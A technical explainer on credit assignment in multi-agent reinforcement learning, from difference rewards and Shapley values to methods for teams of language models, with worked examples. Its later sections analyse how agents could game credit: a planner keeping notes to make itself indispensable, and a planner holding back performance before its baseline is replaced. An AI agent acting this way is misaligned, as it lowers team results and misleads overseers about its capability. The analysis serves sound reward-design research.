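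A shared reward is always factored, because it is G. Being factored is a stronger condition than G rising whenever every agent's reward rises. Wolpert and Tumer illustrate the difference with rush-hour traffic. If each driver is rewarded for a quick journey and G is the sum of these rewards, anything that makes every journey quicker also raises G. But each driver chooses a route alone, and a choice that saves one driver two minutes may delay thirty others by a minute each, raising that driver's reward while lowering G.

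Learning can settle at a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no agent can increase its own reward by changing only its own behaviour. *Theory of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003) showed that when every agent's reward is factored, the Nash equilibria are exactly the outcomes in which no agent can increase G by acting alone.

These outcomes are not always the best. Suppose two robots each choose between an old tool and a new one. G is 10 if both use the new tool, 5 if both use the old one, and 0 if they differ. When both use the old tool, they are at an equilibrium, because either would lower G from 5 to 0 by switching alone.

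Some rewards are only partly factored. As one measure of how factored a reward is, Wolpert suggests the probability that a random change by one agent moves that agent's reward and the global reward G in the same direction.

### Learnability

An agent with a factored reward still has to find out which of its actions increase that reward. Learnability is the ratio of signal to noise:

learnability = (average change in the reward when only this agent acts differently) ÷ (average change in the reward when only the other agents act differently).

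Both averages ignore whether the reward goes up or down.

Suppose 101 rovers each have an even chance of finding a rock sample, and the shared reward G is the number of samples found. A rover's own success adds 1 to G, but the number found by the other hundred has a standard deviation of 5, so chance variation in their results hides the rover's effect. With 10,000 others, the standard deviation is 50. Averaging reduces this noise only in proportion to the square root of the number of trials, so a team a hundred times as large needs about a hundred times as many trials for a rover to detect the same effect.

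Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, compare this with stock options. Options give employees a reason to help the company whatever its size, but they usually work better in small companies. In a large one, an employee can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

A reward that depends only on the agent's own action has no noise, so its learnability is infinite. But such a reward is usually not factored, and in general no set of rewards can be both factored and perfectly learnable for every agent.

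### Subtracting what the agent cannot change

The general form of a difference reward is

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − F(z₋ᵢ),

where F can be any function of what the other agents do, as long as it does not depend on agent i. The proof that this is factored takes two lines. If agent i alone changes its behaviour, z becomes z′ while z₋ᵢ stays the same, so

Dᵢ(z′) − Dᵢ(z) = [G(z′) − F(z₋ᵢ)] − [G(z) − F(z₋ᵢ)]

= G(z′) − G(z).

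When an agent changes its behaviour, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as G does. Factoredness only requires the two to change in the same direction. Wolpert proved that a reward is factored if and only if it is a strictly increasing function of G for each fixed behaviour of the other agents. For example, a designer could double an agent's difference reward on days when its teammates are busy, and the reward would still be factored.

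F is meant to cancel as much as possible of what the other agents add to G. For the rovers, subtracting the number of samples that the others find leaves 1 if this rover finds a sample and 0 if it doesn't, with no noise. Some noise usually remains when the agents' contributions interact.

The proof assumes that the other agents do not react, which is often false when a task takes many steps. Suppose a robot unloading a lorry can either work carefully and move 1 box while its teammates move 10, or rush and move 3 but get in the way, so that they move only 6. G is 11 if it works carefully and 9 if it rushes. If the designer subtracts the boxes its teammates actually moved, the robot gets 1 for working carefully and 3 for rushing, so it learns to rush. The designer should instead subtract the 10 boxes they would have moved without it, which gives 1 for working carefully and −1 for rushing. Devlin,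 Yliniemi and colleagues infer from a general result about modified rewards that difference rewards must change the equilibria in some tasks (*Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2014).

### The wonderful life and aristocrat utilities

Wolpert and Tumer proposed two main choices of F. The wonderful life utility takes its name from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. It compares the real outcome with one in which agent i does some fixed thing c:

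WLUᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, c).

If c means doing nothing, the difference reward is G with the agent minus G without it. Economists use a similar idea to design tolls that charge each driver for the delay they cause others. The 2026 paper *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* applies the same form to teams of language models, giving each model the team's reward minus the reward without that model's contribution.

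Any c makes the reward factored, because G(z₋ᵢ, c) does not depend on what agent i actually did. But learnability tends to be higher when c is close to what the agent usually does. One option for c is an average of the agent's possible actions. For an agent that can go to any of three places, this means putting a third of the agent in each. No real agent can do that, so the designer has to extend G to cover such cases.

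The aristocrat utility instead averages G over the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take them:

AUᵢ(z) = G(z) − E[G | z₋ᵢ].

Suppose that, given its teammates' actions, an agent's three possible actions would make G equal to 6, 9 or 12. If the agent is equally likely to take each action, the average is 9. The aristocrat utility subtracts this average from G, so the three actions score −3, 0 and 3. If the teammates do much better another day, the same actions might make G equal to 106, 109 or 112. The shared reward is then 100 higher whatever the agent does, but the aristocrat utility is still −3, 0 or 3. Under mild assumptions, the aristocrat utility has the highest learnability of any difference reward.

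It is also harder to use, because the average depends on how often the agent takes each action. If the agent in the example learns to take the third action 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the average on the first day rises from 9 to 11.1, and the reward for the third action falls from 3 to 0.9. A designer who calculates the average before training will have the wrong one as soon as the agent improves. The wonderful life utility avoids this problem because c stays fixed.

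### A crowded beach

Devlin and colleagues tested difference rewards in a game where 100 agents share a beach with five sections. At each step, an agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring section. If x people are on a section, their total enjoyment is x·exp(−x/7), which peaks at about 2.58 when x = 7. G is the sum of this enjoyment over all five sections. The local score gives each agent the total enjoyment of its own section.

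Suppose one section has 7 people, the next has 40, and someone moves from the crowded section to the quiet one. Their local score rises from 0.13 to 2.55, so an agent that learns from local scores would make this move. But G goes down. The difference reward for a person on a section with x people is

x·exp(−x/7) − (x − 1)·exp(−(x − 1)/7),

because nothing changes on the other sections if that person disappears. It falls from −0.0165 to −0.0239 when the person moves, and G falls by the same amount, about 0.0074.

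Dividing a section's enjoyment equally among the people on it shows why. The newcomer to the quiet section enjoys 0.319, but the seven people already there lose 0.049 each, or 0.343 in total, so the newcomer's presence lowers overall enjoyment by 0.024. Staying in the crowd would lower it by only 0.016, because the people there have very little enjoyment left to lose.

The best arrangement puts 7 people on each of four sections and the remaining 72 on the fifth, for a total of about 10.30. An even split of 20 people per section gives 5.74. Agents with local scores can get stuck at the even split, because moving to the next section would lower an agent's score from 1.15 to 1.05. With difference rewards, the same move raises the agent's reward from −0.110 to −0.103, so agents have a reason to start crowding one section and leave the others pleasant.

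In the one-step version of the game, agents trained on local scores did worst, those trained on the shared reward did much better, and those trained on difference rewards did better still. The experiment used 30 separate runs.

Devlin and colleagues also report a task in which local scores did better. Four agents searched a grid for four points of interest, and only the best observation of each point counted towards G. On a 10-by-10 grid, local scores did as well as difference rewards. On a 100-by-100 grid, where actions sometimes failed, local scores did significantly better. Devlin and colleagues explain that agents rarely interfere with each other in this task, and that a local score responds strongly to an agent's own actions. If local scores seldom encourage actions that lower G, switching to difference rewards may not be worth the weaker signal. Difference rewards did better than local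 scores on the larger grid only after the researchers added a bonus for moving away from the starting area. The bonus increased performance by 196%.

### Collecting tokens

*Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) tests difference rewards in a task that takes many steps. Agents move around a square grid and pick up tokens worth between 0 and 1. A token disappears when an agent takes it and comes back only at the start of the next episode. G is the total value of the tokens the team collects, much as a group of Mars rovers could be scored by the total scientific value of the rocks it brings in.

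Some agents received a selfish reward, the value of the tokens they collected themselves, and others received the shared reward. The rest received the aristocrat utility or one of two wonderful life utilities, whose default was either no action or an average action. With no action as the default, an agent gets credit only for tokens that nobody else would have picked up.

The first layout had the most valuable tokens in one corner, a smaller concentration near the centre, where the agents started, and tokens of little value everywhere else. With 40 agents on a 20-by-20 grid, the selfish reward did worse than random moves because all the agents headed for the same corner and competed for the same tokens. The shared reward did slightly better, but agents learned slowly from it. The aristocrat utility did very well, as did the wonderful life utility when the default was to take no action. With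 an average action as the default, the wonderful life utility was almost optimal.

Tumer and Agogino then used 100 agents on a 32-by-32 grid. The shared reward worked even less well, while the best difference reward kept its lead. To separate the effects of team size and difficulty, they also varied the number of agents from 10 to 100, scaling the number of squares and the total value of the tokens in proportion and giving larger teams more time. The shared reward worked much less well as the team grew, but the difference rewards were not strongly affected.

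Difference rewards can be unnecessary for a small team. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several models each handle one region of a medical image and another combines their findings. The researchers found that a simple shared reward was sufficient.

The selfish reward did better in a second layout, where moderately valuable tokens surrounded the best ones, so agents that arrived too late for the best still found something useful. It did worse again when the tokens were in randomly placed clusters separated by empty patches. The wonderful life utilities did well in all three layouts. How well a selfish reward works therefore depends on whether the agents happen to pursue different things.

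The aristocrat utility performed worse than the theory suggests. With four possible moves at each of 20 steps, an agent has about a trillion routes, too many to average over. Tumer and Agogino therefore averaged over only the last move and treated all four directions as equally likely. This approximation did no better than comparing against the agent's absence, and clearly worse than comparing against an average action.

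A smaller example with two agents and two tokens shows why selfish agents get stuck. Each agent can make two moves. Agent 2 starts next to a token worth 10, but can reach a token worth 5 if it goes the other way. Agent 1 can reach the token worth 10 in two moves, and heads for it whichever way agent 2 goes.

| Agent 2 goes for | G | Selfish rewards (agents 1 and 2) | Difference rewards (agents 1 and 2) |
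|---|---|---|---|
| The token worth 10 | 10 | 0 and 10 | 0 and 0 |
| The token worth 5 | 15 | 10 and 5 | 10 and 5 |

With selfish rewards, agent 2 prefers the 10 and the team collects only one token. This is an equilibrium, since neither agent can do better by changing its own moves. Even if the agents could negotiate, no other outcome would increase both of their selfish rewards. If they found the outcome that is better for the team by accident, agent 2 would soon leave it, because it could get 10 instead of 5.

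With difference rewards, agent 2 earns a net reward of zero for taking the token worth 10, because agent 1 would have collected it one step later. Agent 2 receives +10 when it takes the token and −10 when agent 1 arrives at the empty square. Taking the other token earns agent 2 a reward of 5, so it does that, and the team collects 15.

### When two agents do the same job

In the top row of the table, both agents reach the token worth 10, and each gets a difference reward of 0 because the team would still have the token if that agent left. This is the right reward for an agent deciding whether it could be more useful elsewhere, but it poorly describes what the two agents achieve together, since the team would lose all 10 if neither went there.

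The same thing happens whenever agents are perfect substitutes. If two guards watch a door that either could protect alone, each gets 0. Neither has any reason to stay, and if both leave, the door is unprotected. The equilibrium argument doesn't rule this out, because it covers only changes by one agent at a time, while in training all the agents change at once. Once both guards have left, a guard who returns alone gets full credit, so both may return and get 0 again.

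Difference rewards for substitutes therefore add up to less than G, whereas the contribution scores for the car and its keys added up to more.

### When a job needs several agents

Difference rewards also give a poor signal when the agents are complements. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer (2019), in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, study rovers that must observe a site at the same time. Suppose a site is worth 12 but needs three observers. G is 0 with one rover there and still 0 without it, so the rover's difference reward is 0 even though it did something useful.

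A shared reward doesn't help, because G is also 0. The rovers have to arrive together by chance before they can learn anything from either reward. If three rovers each have a 5% chance of being at the site at the right moment, and their movements are independent, all three will be there about once in 8,000 attempts.

Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, propose a repair. Instead of imagining the team without the agent, the designer imagines the team with extra copies of it. With n copies, the reward is

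D++ᵢ(n) = [G(z with n copies of agent i added) − G(z)] ÷ n.

The designer first calculates the ordinary difference reward, then calculates D++ with enough copies of the agent for it and its copies to do the whole job alone. If the ordinary reward is at least as high as D++, the agent receives the ordinary reward. Otherwise, the designer adds copies one at a time until they increase G, and gives the agent the D++ value for that number of copies.

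If the distance to the site doesn't matter, the rewards in the example are as follows:

| Rovers at the site | G | Difference reward for each | Reward for each after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A lone rover needs two copies to complete the job, so it gets 12/2 = 6. When a second rover arrives, one copy is enough, so both get 12. When the third arrives, extra copies add nothing, so the rovers get the ordinary difference reward. A rover now has a reason to go to the site and wait, which makes it easier for the others to learn to join it.

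Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ with 12 simulated robots and 10 sites. Each site needed three observations in one version and six in another. The robots did better with D++ than with either the shared reward or the ordinary difference reward.

With this repair, the reward is no longer factored. Suppose a rover can observe another site alone, which would add 4 to G, or go to the site worth 12 and wait. It gets 4 for the observation and 6 for waiting, so it waits, even if no other rover ever comes. This is a reasonable gamble early in training, when the other rovers may still learn to come. But if a designer keeps the imaginary partners after training, the rover could end up always choosing large jobs it can't finish over smaller ones it can.

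Copies also have the wrong abilities when a job requires different kinds of agent. If a site needs one rover with a camera, one with a drill and one with a radar, three rovers with cameras can't do the job. Rahmattalabi and colleagues reported gains for D++ in mixed teams of nine robots, but Dixit and colleagues found that agents in other mixed teams failed to coordinate when their imaginary partners were copies of themselves.

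Dixit and colleagues therefore let each agent learn which types of partner to imagine. The agent keeps track of which types have produced a reward and chooses those more often, but still tries the others sometimes in case its early experience was misleading. A designer who already knows which types tend to be useful can make the agent favor them from the start. In simulations with 10 rovers and 18 sites, this method did over 40% better than imagining partners of random types, and it kept its advantage with up to 15 types of rover.

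## Working out what would have happened without the part

A difference reward subtracts the value of a situation that never happened, so the designer has to calculate that value, find it by simulation or estimate it from other runs.

This is easiest when the designer wrote G as a formula. In the beach game, removing one person changes the enjoyment on only one section, and everyone on that section gets the same difference reward, so five extra calculations score all 100 agents. The scores are exact as long as the other agents would have acted the same way without the removed person.

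If G comes from a simulator, the designer has to run the simulation again for each agent. A team of 100 then needs 101 runs to score a single outcome, and any mistake in the simulator becomes a mistake in the scores. Outside a simulator, the designer can rarely repeat the same events without one agent.

### A critic that averages over an agent's own actions

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) replaced the extra simulations with predictions. Its method, COMA, uses a neural network, called a critic, that learns from experience to predict the return. The agents need the critic only during training, when it receives the state of the world and every agent's actions.

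Let Q(s, a) be the return that the critic predicts when the agents take the actions a in state s, and let πᵢ(a′) be the probability that agent i takes the action a′. Agent i's score is

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′)·Q(s, a₋ᵢ, a′),

where the sum covers every action a′ open to agent i, and the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ stay fixed.

This is the aristocrat utility with predictions in place of G. COMA recalculates the average at every update. Subtracting the average does not change the expected update, because the average does not depend on which action the agent took. The designer also doesn't have to pick a default action, which Foerster and colleagues considered difficult in many applications.

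COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and has one output for each action of the agent it is scoring. With five agents that have ten actions each, it needs only ten outputs, whereas a critic with one output for every combination of actions would need an impractical 100,000.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, where each unit could see only part of the battlefield. On average, it did significantly better than the other methods they tested that use a critic. Its best teams were competitive with central controllers that could see the full state of the game. But the scores are only as accurate as the critic's predictions, and ordinary training offers no way to check a prediction about an action the unit didn't take.

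Language models raise a further problem. Their actions are whole messages, and nobody can list every message a model might have written.

### Removing one model from a team

CCPO, the method in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, runs the team without one of its members. In a team of two language models, the Thinker reads a maths problem and writes some reasoning, then the Solver reads both and writes the final answer. The Solver also answers the problem without seeing the Thinker's reasoning, and the Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the score the Solver gets alone.

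| Team's answer | Solver's answer alone | Shared reward | Thinker's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

A shared reward would encourage the Thinker in the second row, although the Solver did not need help, and would be the same in the last two rows, although the Thinker did damage in one of them. The Solver cannot be scored by comparing results with and without it, because without it there is no final answer. Its reward is instead a mixture of the team's score and the score it gets working alone.

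The researchers trained four open language models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, on 7,500 problems. With group-relative training, the percentages of correct answers on two of the tests were as follows:

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
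| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

CCPO did better than shared reward on MATH500 for all four models, but only by 1 to 2.2 points. The changes on AMC23 are larger and less reliable. Every AMC23 score is a multiple of 2.5 points, which suggests the test has 40 problems, so the fall from 57.5 to 45.0 would be a difference of five problems. AIME25 is a harder test with 30 problems, and results are given for two models. With CCPO, one model got one fewer problem right than with shared reward, and the other got two fewer. Shared reward also beat CCPO on MATH500 for one model when a related training algorithm was used, by 87.0 to 84.4.

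All of these figures come from single runs, and CCPO used more computation because the Solver had to answer each problem extra times. The results therefore suggest that contribution scores can help such a team, but they don't show that the scores are worth the extra computation. Shared reward was most competitive where the Solver could already solve many of the problems alone. In those cases most of the Thinker's credits are 0, which leaves it little to learn from.

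The researchers also removed the Thinker after training. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61.0 to 56.4 for the smallest model, from 53.4 to 52.0 for Llama and from 77.6 to 76.0 for the larger Qwen2.5. So the Solvers were using the Thinkers' reasoning, though it added less than five points to each model's accuracy.

Removing an agent measures whether its presence helped, not whether it wrote a good message. Suppose a team succeeds 40% of the time without a Thinker and 60% of the time with one. A message that gives a 50% chance of success gets an average credit of +0.1, although it is worse than what the Thinker usually writes. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proved that extra runs cannot remove the 0.2 gap between the two success rates, because it is a real difference between two situations and not a sampling error. The gap is the same for every message the Thinker might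 have written at that point, so it doesn't affect which message comes out best, but it does affect comparisons between agents or between different points in a run.

Chen and colleagues measured the gap on 150 maths problems with a team of three agents. In 52 of the problems, the first agent's message strongly influenced the final answer and some messages were better than others. The gap on these problems averaged only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it varied widely. For a quarter of them it was 0.19 or more, and for another quarter the team scored at least 0.08 higher with the message removed. Some of this spread is chance, since each estimate comes from only a few runs.

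### Going back to a saved transcript

Chen and colleagues avoid the gap by replacing the message instead of removing the agent. Their method, C3, has four steps:

1. Run the team and save the transcript.
2. Go back to the point where an agent wrote a message, and have the same model write several alternatives.
3. Insert each alternative and let the later agents finish the task, several times if the budget allows.
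4. Average the final rewards for each alternative, and subtract the average for the other alternatives.

If four alternative messages lead to success rates of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the first scores 1 − (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 0.67, and the others score 0, −0.33 and −0.33. Each baseline excludes the message's own success rate because a good message would otherwise raise its own baseline. This is similar to group-relative training, but everything before the message is identical, so the scores can differ only because of the message and chance.

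Chen and colleagues proved that these scores are correct on average if the transcript records everything that affects what happens next. A team whose members read only the transcript meets this condition. If the agents use tools or keep a memory, the transcript has to include the tools' results and the memory's contents. If a random component isn't recorded, the designer can draw it again, which adds noise but no bias. The proof doesn't hold if, for example, an agent has deleted a file, because restoring the text of the conversation does not bring the file back.

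Being correct on average still leaves noise. With n alternatives and c continuations of each, the variance of a score is

σ²/c + σ²/((n − 1)c),

where σ² is the variance of the final reward for a given message. Suppose the team succeeds half the time, so σ² is 0.25. Four alternatives with four continuations each then give a variance of 0.083, or a standard deviation of 0.29, which could easily hide a real difference of 0.1 between two messages. The formula doesn't contain the number of agents, and in tests on six kinds of team, with between 2 and 10 messages per run, the measured noise was 0.90 to 1.07 times the prediction.

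Long chains can still be hard to score, because a single message may make little difference. To test this, Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half and used each half to rank the alternatives for the first message. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. The first agent in the chain of ten only restates the problem, so its alternatives were almost equally good.

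They also compared C3 with a critic trained on the same kind of runs, checking how well each one's ranking of the alternatives matched a ranking based on 16 new continuations of each alternative. The correlation was 0.69 for C3, which used four continuations, and 0.29 for the critic. Two separate rankings from 16 continuations have a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the limit. The critic was a small text model, and a larger one might do better, but training this one on four times as many runs did not bring it up to C3's level. Once trained, though, a critic can score a new message without further runs.

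A two-agent team trained with C3 scored 82.8% on MATH500, against 74.5% with shared reward and 69.3% with a learned critic, averaged over five runs of each. On three other maths tests, the differences between C3 and shared reward were small enough to be chance. The large gain on MATH500 came with messages limited to 512 tokens (word fragments). With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model scored 88.5% before any training, and C3 raised this only to 89.5%.

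Re-running does not have to increase the compute needed for training. For each problem, Chen and colleagues sampled two messages from the first agent and four replies to each, which produced eight final answers from 10 messages. Eight separate runs of the team would need 16 messages to produce the same number of answers. With the longer limit, C3 used 120 million training tokens and the critic-based method used 192 million.

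### Agents that respond to earlier ones

Running a team again takes a lot of time or effort when the final reward comes from a slow test or a human judge. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) estimates the counterfactuals from completed runs instead. It studies teams whose members act in a fixed order, so each agent can respond to the ones before it.

In such a team, an agent's baseline cannot hold the later agents' actions fixed, because those actions are partly the result of its own. Agent k's score is instead

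E[G | actions of agents 1 to k] − E[G | actions of agents 1 to k − 1],

which is the expected result just after agent k acts minus the expected result just before. Deshmukh and colleagues call the underlying reward the sequential aristocrat utility.

COSAC estimates the two expectations by fitting a simple model of G to a batch of runs. The basic model is a sum with one term for each agent's action. The terms for earlier agents cancel, leaving a direct effect through the agent's own term and an indirect effect through the agents after it.

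For example, suppose a planner chooses between outlines A and B with equal probability. In the fitted model, A adds 1 to the total and B adds 2. A coder then writes either a short program, which adds 5, or a long one, which adds 0. The coder writes the short program 80% of the time after A and 20% of the time after B. The expected total is 1 + 4 = 5 for A and 2 + 1 = 3 for B. The average is 4, so A scores 5 − 4 = +1. This score is the sum of A's direct effect, 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and its indirect effect through the coder, 4 − 2.5 = +1.5. If the designer scored the planner only on the direct effect, it would learn to choose B, which has the lower expected total.

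COSAC estimates the indirect effect by having the later agents write new continuations and scoring them with the fitted model. This requires running the language models again, but not the real test. With 12 runs, four agents and four continuations of each action, Deshmukh and colleagues' formula gives 192 extra tests for C3 and none for COSAC.

However, the scores depend on how well the model fits. Deshmukh and colleagues proved an upper limit on the resulting error, which is zero if the fit is exact. They also tested a game that pays +1 if two agents' choices are both odd or both even and −1 otherwise, so actions matter only in combination. With only separate terms for individual choices, the model explained 18% of the variation in reward, and the agents learned more slowly than they did with shared reward. Adding a term for every pair of choices raised the share explained to 64%, and the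 agents then learned faster than with shared reward.

Whether the extra work improves results can depend on the size of the team. Deshmukh and colleagues tested this on simulated teams, giving every method the same number of reward evaluations and measuring regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward. Shared reward had slightly lower regret than COSAC with two agents (0.116 against 0.125), but COSAC had lower regret with ten (0.102 against 0.125). C3 did worst at both sizes, at 0.244 and 0.273, because it used many of its evaluations on counterfactuals and could update the agents less often.

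The evidence from language models is weaker. Four small models planned, wrote, reviewed and finalised short Python programs. Averaged over training, COSAC's shortfall from a perfect test score was 0.052, against 0.133 for shared reward. But one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the gain, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051). In 22 of 30 paired runs, the two methods ended with the same reward, so any advantage was mainly in how quickly the team learned. COSAC also had to sort the models' messages into groups of similar texts, because it can't fit a separate term to every possible message.

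### The baseline must not depend on the agent's own actions

Like the proof for difference rewards, all of these methods require that the agent being scored cannot change its own baseline. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) applies this condition to baselines that a designer subtracts from a critic's predictions.

If the baseline depends on the agent's own action, the agent's score can rank its actions in the opposite order from G, the score of the whole. Suppose G is 10 if the agent chooses A and 8 if it chooses B. If the baseline is 5 after A but 1 after B, subtracting it from G gives scores of 5 and 7, so the agent learns to choose B.

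A baseline that meets the condition may still not reduce noise. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) treats whether a baseline meets the condition and whether it reduces noise as separate questions. For example, if the Solver almost always fails alone, its solo score is nearly always 0, so subtracting it barely changes the shared reward.

An agent that acts more than once may be able to reduce what its colleagues could achieve without it. Suppose a planner first decides whether to share its notes with a coder, and the two then work on a program together. The designer scores the planner by comparing the result with what the coder would have achieved if the planner had left just before they started working together.

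| Planner's choice in the first stage | G | G if the planner leaves after the first stage | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the notes | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Keep the notes | 9 | 2 | 7 |

Keeping the notes lowers G by 1 and raises the planner's score by 5. In ordinary reinforcement learning, later rewards also count towards earlier choices, so the planner learns to make itself indispensable. The score would be harmless if it trained only the planner's behaviour in the second stage, after the notes have been shared or kept.

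Wolpert and Tumer had already described a version of the wonderful life utility that prevents this, because its baseline removes everything the agent's first action could affect. If the coder would have achieved 6 without ever having a planner, the planner scores 4 for sharing its notes and 3 for keeping them. C3 instead avoids the problem by scoring each message separately, according to its effect on the final result. Sharing the notes then beats keeping them by 10 to 9, and the score for a later message doesn't affect that choice.

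The proofs hold the other agents fixed while one agent learns, so they don't rule out a slower way for an agent to raise its credit. In CCPO, nothing the Thinker writes can change the Solver's solo answer in the same attempt. Over many attempts, however, the Solver might learn to rely on the Thinker and get worse at working alone, which would raise the Thinker's credit. Rewarding the Solver partly for its solo answers works against this, but the weight on those answers falls as the Thinker's measured contribution rises, so the protection is weakest when the Solver appears to depend on the Thinker most. With the settings in the CCPO experiments, the weight is 50% when the average contribution is zero and 27% when the average equals one standard deviation.

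This kind of manipulation follows from the arithmetic, but the main experiments on CCPO, C3 and COSAC report no agent that undermined its colleagues. They measured accuracy, noise and speed of learning, and were not designed to detect manipulation. CCPO's removal test gives some indirect evidence that the Solvers had not become helpless. Without their Thinkers, the three trained Solvers scored 56.4, 52.0 and 76.0 on MATH500, compared with 54.0, 46.2 and 74.4 for the full teams before training. The scores of the untrained Solvers working alone would be a better comparison, since a Solver can sometimes do better without a Thinker.

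### Absent, average or previous version

The designer still has to choose what to compare the agent's action with. Suppose a planner's message gives its team an 80% chance of success. The chance would be 50% with no planner, 75% with the planner's average message and 60% with an older version of the planner.

| Default | Baseline | Score | What the score rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.50 | +0.30 | Being needed |
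| Average | 0.75 | +0.05 | Doing better than usual |
| Previous version | 0.60 | +0.20 | Having improved |

A second message with a 70% chance of success would score 0.10 less than the first under every default, so when training one agent on one task, the choice of default mainly affects noise. The choice matters more when the designer compares agents or decides which ones to keep.

Removing an agent's output is the natural default for deciding whether a team needs that agent at all. But other agents that have always received a plan from it may be confused without one, and the agent then gets credit for any performance lost to their confusion. The designer must also decide what replaces the missing output. Chen and colleagues tried an empty message and a placeholder that contributed nothing, and found no detectable difference between them.

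The average usually removes more noise, and the other agents receive the kind of message they normally get. But it is a poor guide to an agent's overall worth, because a planner scores 0 every time if its messages are all equally good or all equally useless.

A previous version of the agent gives a baseline that stays fixed while the agent improves. C3 keeps such a baseline for one round of training at a time, freezing a copy of the model at the start of the round and drawing the alternatives from that copy. An older copy would measure progress over a longer period. The independence condition holds until the designer replaces the copy with a newer one, because the agent's recent behaviour then becomes its next baseline. Suppose a planner that could succeed 80% of the time holds back to 60% just before the replacement. It loses 0.2 in that round but scores 0.2 more in every later round until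 the next replacement. If training maximises the planner's total score over many rounds, it rewards holding back, even though holding back never raises G.

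## Shapley values: averaging a part's contribution over all groupings

A part's contribution depends on which other parts are present, but a difference reward measures it only in the full team. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could join.

Let v(C) be the value of G when only the members of group C take part, on a scale where the empty group is worth 0. In a team of n agents, the Shapley value of agent i is

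φᵢ = Σ [|C|!·(n − |C| − 1)! / n!]·[v(C and i) − v(C)],

where the sum covers every group C that does not include i, and |C| is the number of agents in it. The fraction in front is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of C arrive before i.

The car and the keys can join in two orders. The car adds 0 if it joins first and 5 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. The same is true of the keys. Shapley's rule therefore splits the combined value equally here, although infinitely many other divisions are possible.

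### The four axioms

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms, each of which gives a reward designer something useful:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full team. The designer hands out exactly what the team earned.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every group get the same share. Credit depends on what agents contribute and not on their names or positions.
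- Null player: an agent that never changes the value of any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if G is the sum of two objectives, an agent's share of G is the sum of its shares of the two. The designer can work out credit for each objective separately.

Difference rewards also satisfy the last three. They fail only efficiency.

Additivity sometimes makes Shapley values very easy to compute. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) studies teams of language models whose members submit claims, some true and some false. It explains that Shapley credit splits the value of a shared finding among the members who reported it and assigns the penalty for each wrong claim to the member who made it. Suppose a true finding is worth 1 and a wrong claim subtracts 0.25. Two agents that report the same finding get 0.5 each, and a third that makes one wrong claim gets −0.25. Each claim can be scored separately,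 so nobody has to run a smaller team to calculate these values.

### A team worth 14

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives an example with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 each produce 4 alone, and agent 3 produces 1. Any pair produces a bonus of 3, so agents 1 and 2 together are worth 11, and either of them with agent 3 is worth 8. The whole team is worth 14. The six possible orders give the following contributions:

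| Order of joining | Agent 1 adds | Agent 2 adds | Agent 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5.67 | 5.67 | 2.67 |

Every row adds up to 14, so the averages do too. An agent's difference reward uses only the orders in which that agent comes last. These rewards are 14 − 8 = 6 each for agents 1 and 2 and 14 − 11 = 3 for agent 3, which add up to 15.

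We can see where the extra 1 comes from by writing G as a sum with one term for each group, where a term counts only if every agent in the group is present. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, build their theory on this decomposition, which exists for any G. In the example, the terms for single agents are 4, 4 and 1, and the term for each pair is 3. These add up to 18, but G for all three agents is 14, so the term for the group of three is −4.

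Shapley's rule splits each term equally among the group's members. Difference rewards give every member the whole term, because the term disappears if any one of them leaves. They therefore count each of the three pair terms twice, which adds 9 too much, and the three-way term of −4 three times, which subtracts 8 too much, for a net error of +1. Garrido-Merchán attributes this error to counting complements twice, which is right about the pairs but omits the triple-counted −4 that offsets most of their excess.

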